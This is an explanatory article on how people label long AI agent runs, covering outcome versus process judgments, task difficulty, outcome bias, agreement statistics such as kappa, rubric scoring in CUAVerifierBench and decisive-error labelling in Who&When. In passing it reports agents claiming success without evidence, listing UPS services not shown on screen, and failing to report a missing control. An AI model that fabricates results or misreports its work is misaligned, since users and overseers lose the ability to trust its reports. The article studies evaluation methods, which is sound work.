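# How well human annotators judge the strategy of long AI agent runs

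## What judging an agent's strategy involves

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the results. A run (many papers say "trajectory") is the full record of one attempt, starting with the user's instruction. Each recorded action, message or tool result is a step, though studies count steps differently. Runs commonly have tens of steps, and some have hundreds. Researchers ask people to read and label these records, partly to compare agents and partly to check the automatic judges, usually other language models, that grade runs in bulk. Some of the labels concern the agent's strategy, or plan, which is the overall approach the run follows, whether the agent states it or a reader has to infer it from the agent's choices.

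An agent's strategy has to be judged separately from its individual steps, because an agent can carry out every step correctly and still follow a poor plan. Suppose a purchasing department asks an agent to list every supplier whose safety certificate has expired. There are 240 suppliers, and the agent may take 200 steps. It opens the suppliers' pages one at a time and writes down each expiry date, using two steps per supplier. After 100 suppliers it has no steps left. None of the steps contains a mistake, but the agent had enough information to see that the plan was poor. Checking all 240 suppliers this way would take 480 steps, and the first page of the supplier portal had a button that exports all the dates as one table.

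In another invented case, a resident asks an agent for the current building permit fee in a small town. The agent goes to the town's website, where the fee schedule should be, but it is down for maintenance. The agent tries again later and looks for a copy elsewhere, but finds only one from three years ago, so it tells the resident that it could not confirm the current fee. This run also fails, although it is hard to think of a better plan.

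### Four questions about one run

The simplest judgment to ask of an annotator is an outcome label, which records whether the agent achieved the user's goal. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs on phones as success or failure, with two to four students on each run. They watched a video of the run and could also look through the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. Two students labelling the same run agreed 88.4% of the time. They would presumably have labelled both invented runs as failures, which would be correct.

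Annotators can also judge whether each step was correct. These judgments, called process labels, rate how well the agent acted given what it could control, whatever the result. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three people used task-specific written criteria to score a sample of 50 turns on four dimensions each. The supplier run would score well on many scales of this kind because each page was reasonable to open. A turn-by-turn score has no obvious way to record that the agent should not have been taking these turns at all.

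Judging a strategy also involves identifying where the run went wrong. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out laboratory experiments, attributes each failed run to its first decisive error, defined as the earliest error that the agent does not correct and after which the run can no longer succeed. A more common definition is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. These definitions give different answers for the supplier run. Correcting the agent's first choice would have saved the run, so the more common definition places the error at step 1. But the agent could still have pressed the export button at step 150, so the *EmbodiedLab* definition places the error near the end. The permit run may contain no error, and a form that requires a step number encourages the annotator to invent one.

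The last of the four questions is whether the agent's approach was good. It is the only one whose answer clearly differs between the two invented runs. It is also the hardest for annotators to settle by pointing to something on the screen, and high agreement on success or on individual steps does not imply high agreement on this question.

Some studies handle cases like the permit run by telling annotators to hold the agent responsible only for what it could control. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of computer-use agents, instead uses an automatic filter to discard runs with persistent anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen programs before any person sees them, so that a "fail" means the agent failed. This makes the outcome labels more accurate, but it doesn't address tasks that are simply hard, and it removes runs in which an annotator could have seen how an agent's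 plan deals with a blocked route.

### A poor plan or a hard task

Task difficulty here means how often a competent agent with a good strategy would still fail. A run may fail because the task was hard or because the strategy was poor, and one failure does little to show an annotator which. The invented success rates below illustrate this, assuming that the four combinations of task difficulty and strategy quality are equally likely before anyone looks at the run.

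| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Poor plan | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Suppose there are 400 runs, 100 for each combination of a good or poor plan with an easy or hard task. Among runs with a good plan, 10 fail on easy tasks and 70 on hard ones. Among runs with a poor plan, 70 fail on easy tasks and 95 on hard ones. Of the 245 failed runs, 165 had a poor plan, so the chance that a failed run had a poor plan is about 67%. But 165 of the failed runs also had a hard task, so a failure is as good a reason to blame the task as the plan.

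If the annotator knows that the task was easy, only 80 of the failures are relevant. Of these, 70 had a poor plan, so the chance that the plan was poor rises to 88%. If the annotator knows that the task was hard, the chance is 95 out of 165, or 58%, which is not far above the 50% the annotator started with. How confidently an annotator can judge the plan behind a failed run therefore depends on the task's difficulty, which the run itself may not show.

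An annotator can look for that fact in other runs of the same task. Suppose a different agent, whose plan is also equally likely to be good or poor, tries the task once. If it succeeds, the chance that the first agent's plan was poor rises from 67% to 76%; if it fails, the chance falls to 63%. One extra run helps a little, and more runs help more, but only if they include different approaches. In the table, an agent that always follows a poor plan on an easy task succeeds 30% of the time, and so does one that always follows a good plan on a hard task. An annotator could not tell the two apart even after watching a thousand repeats of either.

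In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) describe two real bug-fixing tasks from the Django web framework that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. They then consider a predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate. They measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The predictor reaches 0.90 across both tasks but only 0.50 within either task, which is no better than chance.

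The same thing happens at scale. Across about 80,000 coding runs, how often each model failed each task was enough to predict success with an AUROC of 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors that read the beginning of the run reached 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. On a second collection of 67,000 runs, these predictors stayed at chance throughout. A person who reads a whole run has more information than a statistical predictor that reads part of it, but the same problem could affect checks on human raters. If raters are checked by whether their low marks go with failures, someone who gives low marks to every run of a hard task will seem to judge well without having noticed anything about the individual runs.

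Evidence of a task's difficulty can come from sources other than repeated runs. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, the benchmark's builders had sorted its tasks into three tiers of difficulty, and agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of runs in the three tiers. This suggests that people who know the tasks well can partly judge difficulty in advance, though an annotator new to a task may not be able to. The time people need for a task is another clue. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time.

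One can try to separate an agent's capability from a task's difficulty by fitting a statistical model to results from many agents on many tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives each agent a capability θ and each task a difficulty β, and fits them so that the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))). When the two are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. The paper notes that β is only apparent difficulty, and may also reflect how feasible the task is, how strict the grading is and how familiar the material is. Bad habits that the agents share could also raise β. If every agent in the data goes through the suppliers page by page, the supplier task will get a high β.

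Repeated runs of the same task often seem to contain the variety an annotator needs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 coding tasks, ten for each task and configuration. Repeats of the same task diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different solution strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. For a large share of tasks, then, whether an annotator sees a success or a failure depends on which attempt they are given.

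Repeated runs of the same model on the same task vary in outcome on more than one benchmark. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which uses scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within three attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a business task on which one model's three runs scored between 0 and 0.679 from an identical starting state. The plans may have been similar and the luck different. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats variation in the agent's plan as a hypothesis to test, which seems right until someone has read the runs side by side.

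### Judging a decision after seeing how it ended

An annotator who reads a run to its end usually finds out whether it worked. Psychologists have long known that knowing the outcome affects how people judge a decision. In the standard work, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) use "outcome bias" to mean rating the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out, when the outcome adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows.

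In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated decisions in 15 short medical cases, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has heart trouble. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it, and his physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, the version with the good ending scored 0.70 higher. The students rated the good ending higher in 44% of pairs and the bad ending higher in 9%. They rated both the same in the rest, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes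 should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

The later experiments mostly rule out other explanations for this effect. In the second experiment, 41 people also rated the importance of arguments against a decision, to test whether a bad outcome just makes people think harder about them. This accounted for part of the effect in some cases and none of it in others. People might also have suspected that the physician knew more than the text told them, so the third experiment used money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. Forty people rated the choice to gamble about 10 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the gamble paid off. They also rated a choice 5 points higher when the rejected option would have turned out badly.

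Experiment 4 used stricter conditions. Its 29 participants read that somebody else performed the operation and that the physician had no further information. Baron and Hershey kept only the ratings of people who said that the outcome should not matter. The bias shrank but remained, at 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale.

The last experiment perhaps comes closest to an annotator's position, because each of the 111 participants saw only one ending. They read about a fellow student who bets on drawing a red card, first from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary deck, or the reverse, and who either wins both times or loses both times. They then said how willing they would be to let the student bet for them. When the mystery deck comes first, the student who loses is the better decision maker, because it makes sense to switch decks after drawing a black card but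 not after drawing a red one. Yet after wins, 13 people became more willing and one became less willing, while after losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The 1988 samples were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, who each saw one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. In standard deviations, the gap was 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, it was 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). Unlike the 1988 students, most of the other participants thought that outcomes should count, and their view may be closer to that of untrained annotators. Every participant learned the outcome, so the study cannot show whether success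 raises ratings or failure lowers them. It is the only replication listed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

Hindsight bias is a different effect, although the two can combine. Once people know what happened, they think it was more likely all along. An annotator with this bias would think anyone could have predicted that the town's website would be down. Baruch Fischhoff introduced the experimental test for hindsight bias in 1975, and its replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones.

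None of these participants were reading agent runs, and Baron and Hershey told theirs the odds, which an annotator of a run rarely knows. This matters because, as Baron and Hershey accept, an outcome is fair evidence when it gives the judge information about what the decision maker knew, or about the odds in similar situations. With the invented success rates above, someone who knows only the result should think a poor plan 67% likely after a failure and 23% likely after a success. Using the result this way is correct, but it becomes bias when the annotator can see the plan and knows how hard the task was, and still marks the run down for failing. Hiding the ending is an obvious remedy, but it would also hide how well the plan worked for whatever came up late in the run.

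Model judges respond to outcomes too. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, had a language model score the quality of the work in 1,255 runs in which agents wrote software tests. They compared its scores with the results of a later check hidden from both agent and judge. Telling the judge how the tests had behaved on the first, visible check raised the AUROC of its process scores by 0.103, from 0.728. Showing it the reference solution made no measurable difference. Part of the apparent improvement in judging the process therefore came from scores that reflected the result the judge had been given. The study involved no human annotators, so it is at most weak evidence about them.

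### What agreement can and cannot show

Hardly any run comes with an answer key for strategy, so studies usually report inter-annotator agreement: how often independent annotators give the same label to the same run. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose that two annotators each call 80% of runs failures, and that they agree on 80% of runs. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would say "failure" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs and both "success" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was available beyond chance:

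kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each annotator had called half the runs failures, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The phone study's runs split almost evenly between success and failure, so its 88.4% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.77 if the annotators used the two labels about equally.

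Because kappa depends on the mix of labels, it can fall even when annotators disagree less often. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators judged outcomes again after seeing an automatic judge's scores. Their disagreements fell from 21 to 18, but kappa also fell, from 0.57 to 0.53, presumably because the labels had become more lopsided. Both numbers are worth checking when a study reports them.

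Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from the pooled labels of all annotators. In the example that is 1 − 0.20/0.32, again 0.375 (with few runs, a small correction applies). Unlike Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, alpha works with any number. It also tolerates missing labels and, on an ordered scale, can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. These features make it convenient for ratings of plan quality.

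Neither statistic measures whether the annotators are right. Suppose two annotators judge the 400 invented runs by outcome alone, calling the plan good if the run succeeded and poor if it failed. They agree on every run, so their kappa is 1, but they are wrong about the 80 good plans that failed and the 35 poor plans that succeeded, which is 29% of the total. Annotators are likely to share this outcome bias, and shared errors raise agreement. Shared instructions can raise it too. The three people who scored turns for *ClawTrack* reached a kappa of 0.874, but they all used the same written criteria and could have agreed just as well if those criteria had been bad.

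*Memphis* (2026) labelled 30 agent runs for four kinds of failure. As a check, two language models labelled the same runs without knowing which agent had produced them. The models agreed with each other on 107 of the 120 labels (kappa 0.78). Their agreement with the authors' labels was lower (kappas of 0.65 and 0.50) because both models marked more failures than the authors had. The kappas don't show whether the models share a tendency to see failures that are not there or the authors were lenient.

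Low agreement is more informative because it sets a minimum on how often annotators are wrong. If a label has two values and one of them is correct, each disagreement means one annotator is wrong, so two annotators who differ on 20% of runs are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Measuring their actual error rate requires some runs whose correct labels are already known. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests model judges on runs whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run is a false positive. The same method could work for human judgments of strategy. For example, researchers could have an agent deliberately go through the suppliers page by page, with the export button in plain view, and count how many annotators object.

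## Web tasks labelled separately for result and for execution

Annotators agree fairly well on whether a web agent completed its task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains labels for 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, covering 351 tasks from five existing test suites. Some tasks take place on working copies of ordinary sites such as a shop or a forum, some on the open web, and some on a platform for company IT and personnel work. Six web-agent researchers read the runs in a viewer that showed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and they could open the website itself if the screenshots were unclear. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions without making progress.

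A second expert labelled one agent's runs on one of the suites, WebArena, and the success labels matched in 89.3% of cases. The experts put this agent's success rate at 42.3%. If both annotators marked success about that often, the kappa is about 0.78, almost the same as in the phone study. But this agreement figure covers only one agent and excludes the suite whose tasks need the most planning.

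Agreement on success was lower, at 79.6%, among the contracted annotators of CUAVerifierBench, a 2026 dataset of web runs from Microsoft Research. They judged a different agent on different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the annotators. Still, they disagreed on about one run in five, even though success is the simplest label.

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which introduced CUAVerifierBench, gives the example of a user who asks for a table through the booking site Resy and gets one through OpenTable. Under the paper's guidelines, annotators ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The guidelines assume this user cares mostly about the main intent and would forgive a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not invented facts or a warranty the user didn't request.

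Under these guidelines, an expert re-read 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled as successes, and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. The Microsoft researchers call this a false positive rate of 27%, but it is more precisely the share of success labels that one expert rejected. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Because the expert reviewed only labelled successes, the check could not have found successes that the original annotators had missed. Still, it suggests that annotators can reach nearly 90% agreement with their colleagues and often disagree with outsiders.

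Success labels also depend on what evidence the judge sees. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CUA-Recovery* that the strongest agents tend to use the command line when it is available, which leaves few or no screenshots. When their model judge read terminal output as well as screenshots, one agent scored 85.0% on a suite of desktop tasks, compared with its official score of 45.1%. The higher figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so part of the increase may come from the extra attempts. A person who looks only at screenshots would presumably miss the evidence in the terminal output too.

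None of these success labels records whether the agent went about the task well. Lù and colleagues' prompt for their model judges includes a question about whether the agent worked optimally, with four possible answers from "complete failure" to "completely optimal". Their guidelines for the human experts list only the other three questions, so there is no human agreement figure for optimality, the question closest to strategy. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* leaves optimality and efficiency to future work.

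When a judge gives only one verdict, opinions about the agent's conduct can affect it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes two customer-service agents that differed by nine percentage points in how often they left the company's database in the correct state. One of four model judges ranked the less successful agent higher because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check does not measure. A human annotator asked for a single verdict could do the same.

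### Obstacles and mistakes

CUAVerifierBench is the most direct attempt so far to separate the two judgments, with both an outcome label and a process label for each run. The researchers built the dataset to test their own automatic judge, the Universal Verifier.

The process label depends on a distinction between failures the agent could have avoided and failures it could not. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* lists four kinds of uncontrollable factor, for which the agent should lose no process points:

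- faults and barriers on the platform, such as a CAPTCHA or a login wall when the agent has no credentials
- things that do not exist, such as a discontinued product or a closed business
- things that are unavailable, such as sold-out items or a restaurant with no tables on the requested date
- searches in which no result meets all the conditions

The controllable factors are mistakes for which the agent should lose points:

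- choosing the wrong product, place, person or service
- reasoning incorrectly about the task
- claiming success without evidence, or making up information
- giving up after a single failed attempt
- execution errors, such as skipping a required step or ignoring a filter the site offers

These lists work well for the permit run, in which the town's website was down. That run gets a failing outcome label but can still get a passing process label, while the supplier run would fail on both. A success label alone would not distinguish the two runs.

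The guidelines are less clear about how hard an agent should try. A blocked run gets full process credit only if the agent clearly reported the obstacle and did not attempt an alternative, but giving up after one failed attempt counts as a controllable failure. The agent in the permit run did look for an alternative and would presumably get full credit, although the rule does not cover that case. The lists also don't specify whether an agent that reaches a dead website should keep going or where else it should look, so the annotator has to make a small judgment of strategy.

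A larger gap is that the guidelines make no allowance for tasks that are difficult but not blocked. Suppose a user wants the cheapest of 60 similar apartments after fees, and every building describes its fees differently. A competent agent with a good plan might fail this task half the time. Nothing on the uncontrollable list applies, so annotators who follow the guidelines count a wrong answer as faulty reasoning, and the agent loses points.

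### Points for sub-goals

The process label comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry a number of points. The score is

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how much it costs to choose a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on 24 November, returning on the 27th, and wants to know if there are no such flights.

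| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Run the specified search on AirAsia | 2 of 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights exist in both directions | 7 of 7 |
| Report the window-seat cost (applies only if direct flights exist) | 1 of 4 |

Direct flights did exist, so all three criteria apply and the score is 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been none, the formula would leave the third criterion out of both sums to avoid penalizing the agent for something impossible, and the same work on the first two would score 9/9.

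The researchers label a score of 0.8 or more as a pass, so the AirAsia run narrowly fails on process. If an annotator gave two points instead of one for the last criterion, the score would be 11/13, or 0.85, and the run would pass.

The choice of criteria can matter even more. In another example, a user asked for a live music event in Nashville and then songs by any of its performers. An early version of the rubric had criteria for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The run earned 5 of 9 points and failed, but the same run earned 5 of 6 and passed when those three criteria were removed.

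The rubrics also limit how much one mistake affects the rest of the score. In one task, an agent had to find the member with the longest last name across two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick but kept the points for reporting the net worth, because it had correctly looked up Timberlake's. Each criterion depends on whether the agent's actions were reasonable given the information it had at that step.

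This rule seems fair as a measure of execution, but it makes the score less useful for judging plans, because much of the harm from a bad early decision comes from its later effects. The rule may also be hard for people to apply in long runs. Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed runs by six agents on computer tasks. For each run, they identified the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task would have stayed solvable. Failures of planning and perception made up 57.3% of these root causes, and the error became visible a median of 17 steps later. An annotator scoring such a run has to trace, for example, a shortfall at step 30 to a choice at step 13. Hu and colleagues could compare each run with a record of the correct value at every step, which annotators of ordinary web runs don't have.

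### Labels before and after seeing the verifier

For the main test of human agreement, outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs, with at least two annotators per run. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. The annotators first practised on ten runs with reference answers.

The annotators then judged each run twice. In the first stage, they saw the task, the run and the rubric's criteria, but no scores. They judged whether the outcome and the process were each successful, and gave a rubric score. In the second stage, they saw the verifier's verdict, scores and reasoning, and said whether they agreed with it on outcome and on process. The annotators hadn't seen the verifier's verdict in the first stage, but they had seen its interpretation of the task, since the verifier had written the rubric.

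*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares two annotators directly on 103 of the runs. The table gives their raw agreement, with kappa in brackets.

| Judgment | Before seeing the verifier | After seeing the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, success or failure | 79.6% (0.57) | 82.5% (0.53) |
| Process, success or failure | 72.8% (0.45) | 72.8% (0.40) |
| Process, rubric score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% (0.36) | – |

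People agree less about execution than about results, however the question is put. The researchers conclude that execution is inherently more subjective. The cut-off at 0.8 explains part of the difference, because two annotators' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, enough to put them on opposite sides of the cut-off, as in the AirAsia example. But the annotators agreed only slightly more when they gave a plain yes or no on process.

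Agreement on strategy could well be lower still, because someone asked whether an agent's approach was sensible usually has to decide what a good approach would look like. These annotators had much of that decided for them, since they all used the same list of criteria with points already assigned.

### Corrected or persuaded

After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, or 16.6%. They changed 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success, all in agreement with the verifier, and one against it. They also changed 25 process judgments, 21 to match a failure verdict, three to match a success verdict and one against the verifier.

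The published error rates imply that, after the annotators' votes were combined, about 30 of the 106 runs counted as successes in the blind stage and about 17 afterwards. The agent's success rate under the second set of labels was therefore a little over half its rate under the first.

The researchers' explanation is that the verifier pointed out failures the annotators had missed. The appendix to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* supports this with comments from one of them, called annotator A, who describes four cases:

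- An agent looking for maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods reached the right page and extracted the names, but never gave the list to the user.
- An agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions set all the right filters, then chose a car although a cheaper one was visible in the results.
- An agent listed services at UPS locations that sounded plausible but appeared nowhere in the screenshots.
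- An agent looking for weekly house cleaning selected a weekly filter on one site, then recommended a provider from another source without confirming that it offered weekly visits.

The annotator was at first inclined to give credit in all four cases. The Porsche case is the clearest, because anyone can check the screenshot for the cheaper car. The annotator summarized it by saying that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

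This is close to the reverse of outcome bias, because the annotator saw a sensible process and assumed a good result. If that is common, asking people for both labels will not be enough to keep the two judgments independent, since either can influence the other. However, these are one annotator's recollections, and the researchers quote them as evidence that their verifier works.

The other explanation is that annotators deferred to the verifier. Across both kinds of judgment, 57 of the 59 changes moved towards its verdict. In the second stage, annotators saw a detailed argument for one answer and had to say whether they agreed, which made it easy to defer.

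Deferring to the verifier could also introduce errors. On a separate set of 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's in-house experts, the published rates imply that the verifier rejected about 26 of the 81 runs that the experts had passed and nearly all of the 59 that they had failed. The experts had therefore passed roughly three in ten of the runs it rejected. That proportion may be lower for the contracted annotators' runs, which contained fewer successes. But if the verifier was similarly strict there, an annotator who always followed it would have changed some correct labels to wrong ones.

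Nearly all the changes went from success to failure, mostly because most of the disagreements were over runs the annotators had labelled as successes. In the blind stage, the verifier rejected roughly 18 of the 30 runs that the annotators' combined labels counted as successes, and passed only about 4 of the 76 they counted as failures. The labels would therefore have moved towards failure whether the annotators were persuaded by good evidence or merely deferred to the verifier.

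In about six runs, the annotators kept a combined label of success although the verifier had called the run a failure. The number of disagreements between them about process also stayed at 28, even though both had read the same reasoning. Perhaps the verifier helped them agree on what was on the screen but not on how much to expect of the agent.

Both explanations are probably true of some changes, and annotator A's cases make it hard to believe that deference accounts for all of them. The study doesn't show how many changes each explains. It doesn't report annotation times or whether people who changed their minds had gone back to the screenshots. It also has no group that simply judged the runs a second time, and some people would presumably have noticed the cheaper Porsche on a second look.

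Three additional tests would help to separate the two explanations. New experts could judge the disputed runs without seeing the earlier labels or the verifier's verdict. If they mostly agreed with the verifier, that would mean the original annotators had missed real failures. A more direct test would use runs whose correct labels are known and include some wrong verdicts with convincing explanations. Annotators who check the evidence should reject the wrong verdicts, while those who defer to the verifier would accept them about as often as the correct ones. A third group could see only the screenshots that the verifier considered relevant, without its verdict or argument. If their labels changed just as much, the evidence would explain the change.

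One of the main results of *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* is that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this result depends on using informed labels, which annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. The paper compares the verifier's kappa of 0.58 on those labels with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. On blind labels, the verifier's kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The result is better supported for process, where the verifier's blind kappa is 0.43, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators.

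### In-house experts and contracted annotators

The in-house experts' labels show that a run can be executed acceptably and still fail. The published rates imply that the experts passed about 106 of their 140 runs on process but only about 81 on outcome, so at least 25 runs, or 18%, fit this description. Some of these may not involve an obstacle, since a run can also lose a few points on its last criterion, stay above 0.8 and still give the user a wrong answer.

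The study doesn't show whether experts separate result from execution better than contracted annotators do, because the two groups didn't label the same runs under the same conditions. The verifier's outcome kappa was 0.64 with the in-house experts and 0.39 with the contractors' blind labels. Greater care by the experts might explain the gap, but so might the tasks, since the two groups labelled runs from different test suites. The researchers also spent three weeks adjusting the verifier to match the in-house labels, which would raise the first figure whatever the experts' skill.

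### A wasteful plan with full marks

A rubric of sub-goals can give full marks to an agent that did everything the task required but went about it badly. Suppose the agent in the supplier example has 500 steps instead of 200, so it can open every supplier's page and finish with a correct list. A second agent presses the export button, filters the table and finishes in ten steps. A natural rubric for this task would have criteria for finding the supplier records, checking all 240 expiry dates and reporting the expired ones, so both agents would get full marks.

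With the original 200 steps, the first agent loses points for the 140 suppliers it never checked. An agent that started well and then stopped for no reason after 100 suppliers could lose the same points. The score shows that both runs are incomplete, but not whether the plan was the cause.

One of the execution errors listed in the guidelines, failure to use available filters, could cover the poor plan, because an export button is a similar feature. But the verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, before it looks at the run, so that the agent's actions don't influence the criteria. A rubric written this way usually can't account for the supplier portal's export button. The verifier later adjusts the rubric for conditions that turn out not to apply and for unrequested side effects, such as a car part that an agent put in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery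 times. It has no such step for shortcuts that the agent overlooked.

The verifier's catalogue of errors has a similar gap. One of its seven categories, "Execution & Strategy", lists arithmetic and reading mistakes, using a different website from the one specified, failing to deliver information already found, being blocked by the website, and leaving parts of the task undone. A slow, repetitive or fragile approach that eventually works would have to go under the category's catch-all entry.

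The repetition question from Lù and colleagues comes somewhat closer, because it concerns how the run unfolded and not only what the agent completed. It would still miss the supplier agent. Every page that agent opens gives it one more expiry date, so it is always making progress, and an annotator could truthfully answer that it never got stuck in a loop.

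## Three experts looking for the decisive error in failed runs

A low process score does not show whether the plan was to blame, so it is more direct to ask people where a run failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts on AI agents to identify where 184 failed runs went wrong, and published the answers as the Who&When dataset.

The runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles take turns working on one task. The tasks are real-world questions from two collections, GAIA and AssistantBench. In 126 of the runs, which have 5 to 10 steps, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 runs, which have 5 to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an agent called the orchestrator plans and instructs the other agents, such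 as one that operates a web browser. For each run, the experts had to name the agent responsible for the failure, the step at which it made the decisive error, and the reason.

### Three rounds of labelling

In the first round, the experts divided the runs equally, so each run had one annotator, who labelled it and noted any doubt about the label. In the second round, they discussed the doubtful labels until they all agreed. In the third, each expert reviewed another's labels to check that they were applying the same standards, and they relabelled runs where necessary.

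The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per run. That is slow, given that two-thirds of the runs had ten steps or fewer. Zhang and colleagues used only 30 GAIA questions with Magentic-One because its long records were so difficult to annotate.

The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they voted on one another's uncertain ones. *DoVer*, a later Microsoft study by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), put the average disagreement before discussion at about 20%. The votes covered only the uncertain labels, which would be between 28 and 55 runs, so this figure doesn't mean that the experts agreed on 80% of all runs. The confident labels had only the third-round check, in which the second expert could see the first one's answer. The original study therefore doesn't measure how often two experts working independently would choose the same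 step in an ordinary run.

### The correction that would have saved the run

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Call the new run τ(t). The action at step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

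If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. Only one agent acts at each step, so the step also determines the responsible agent.

It is less clear what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means the agents make no further mistakes, then any run whose task is still solvable at the first mistake will succeed once that mistake is corrected. The decisive error would then nearly always be the first mistake, even a trivial one. If it means the agents continue as usual from the corrected step, they may make another mistake, and the result depends partly on chance. The annotators probably imagined something in between.

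The instructions to annotators also differ from the definition. They ask annotators to identify the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then to choose one of that agent's steps. Suppose a browsing agent misreads a date at step 4, and at step 9 a second agent, whose job is to check the date, invents a source to confirm it. If correcting either step would save the run, the definition gives step 4, but an annotator who follows the instructions could reasonably choose step 9. The instructions also require annotators to blame an agent even when none has made an obvious mistake. In the permit run, where the town's website was down, perhaps no correction would have led to success, in which case the definition gives no answer.

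Ma and colleagues describe a run from the dataset that shows how hard the definition is to apply. Magentic-One was looking for a particular web page for the year 2015. It made four attempts, each with a new plan. It tried scrolling to the page in the first attempt and using a calendar in the second. Around steps 53 to 55, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated to 2015 and didn't report that the control was missing.

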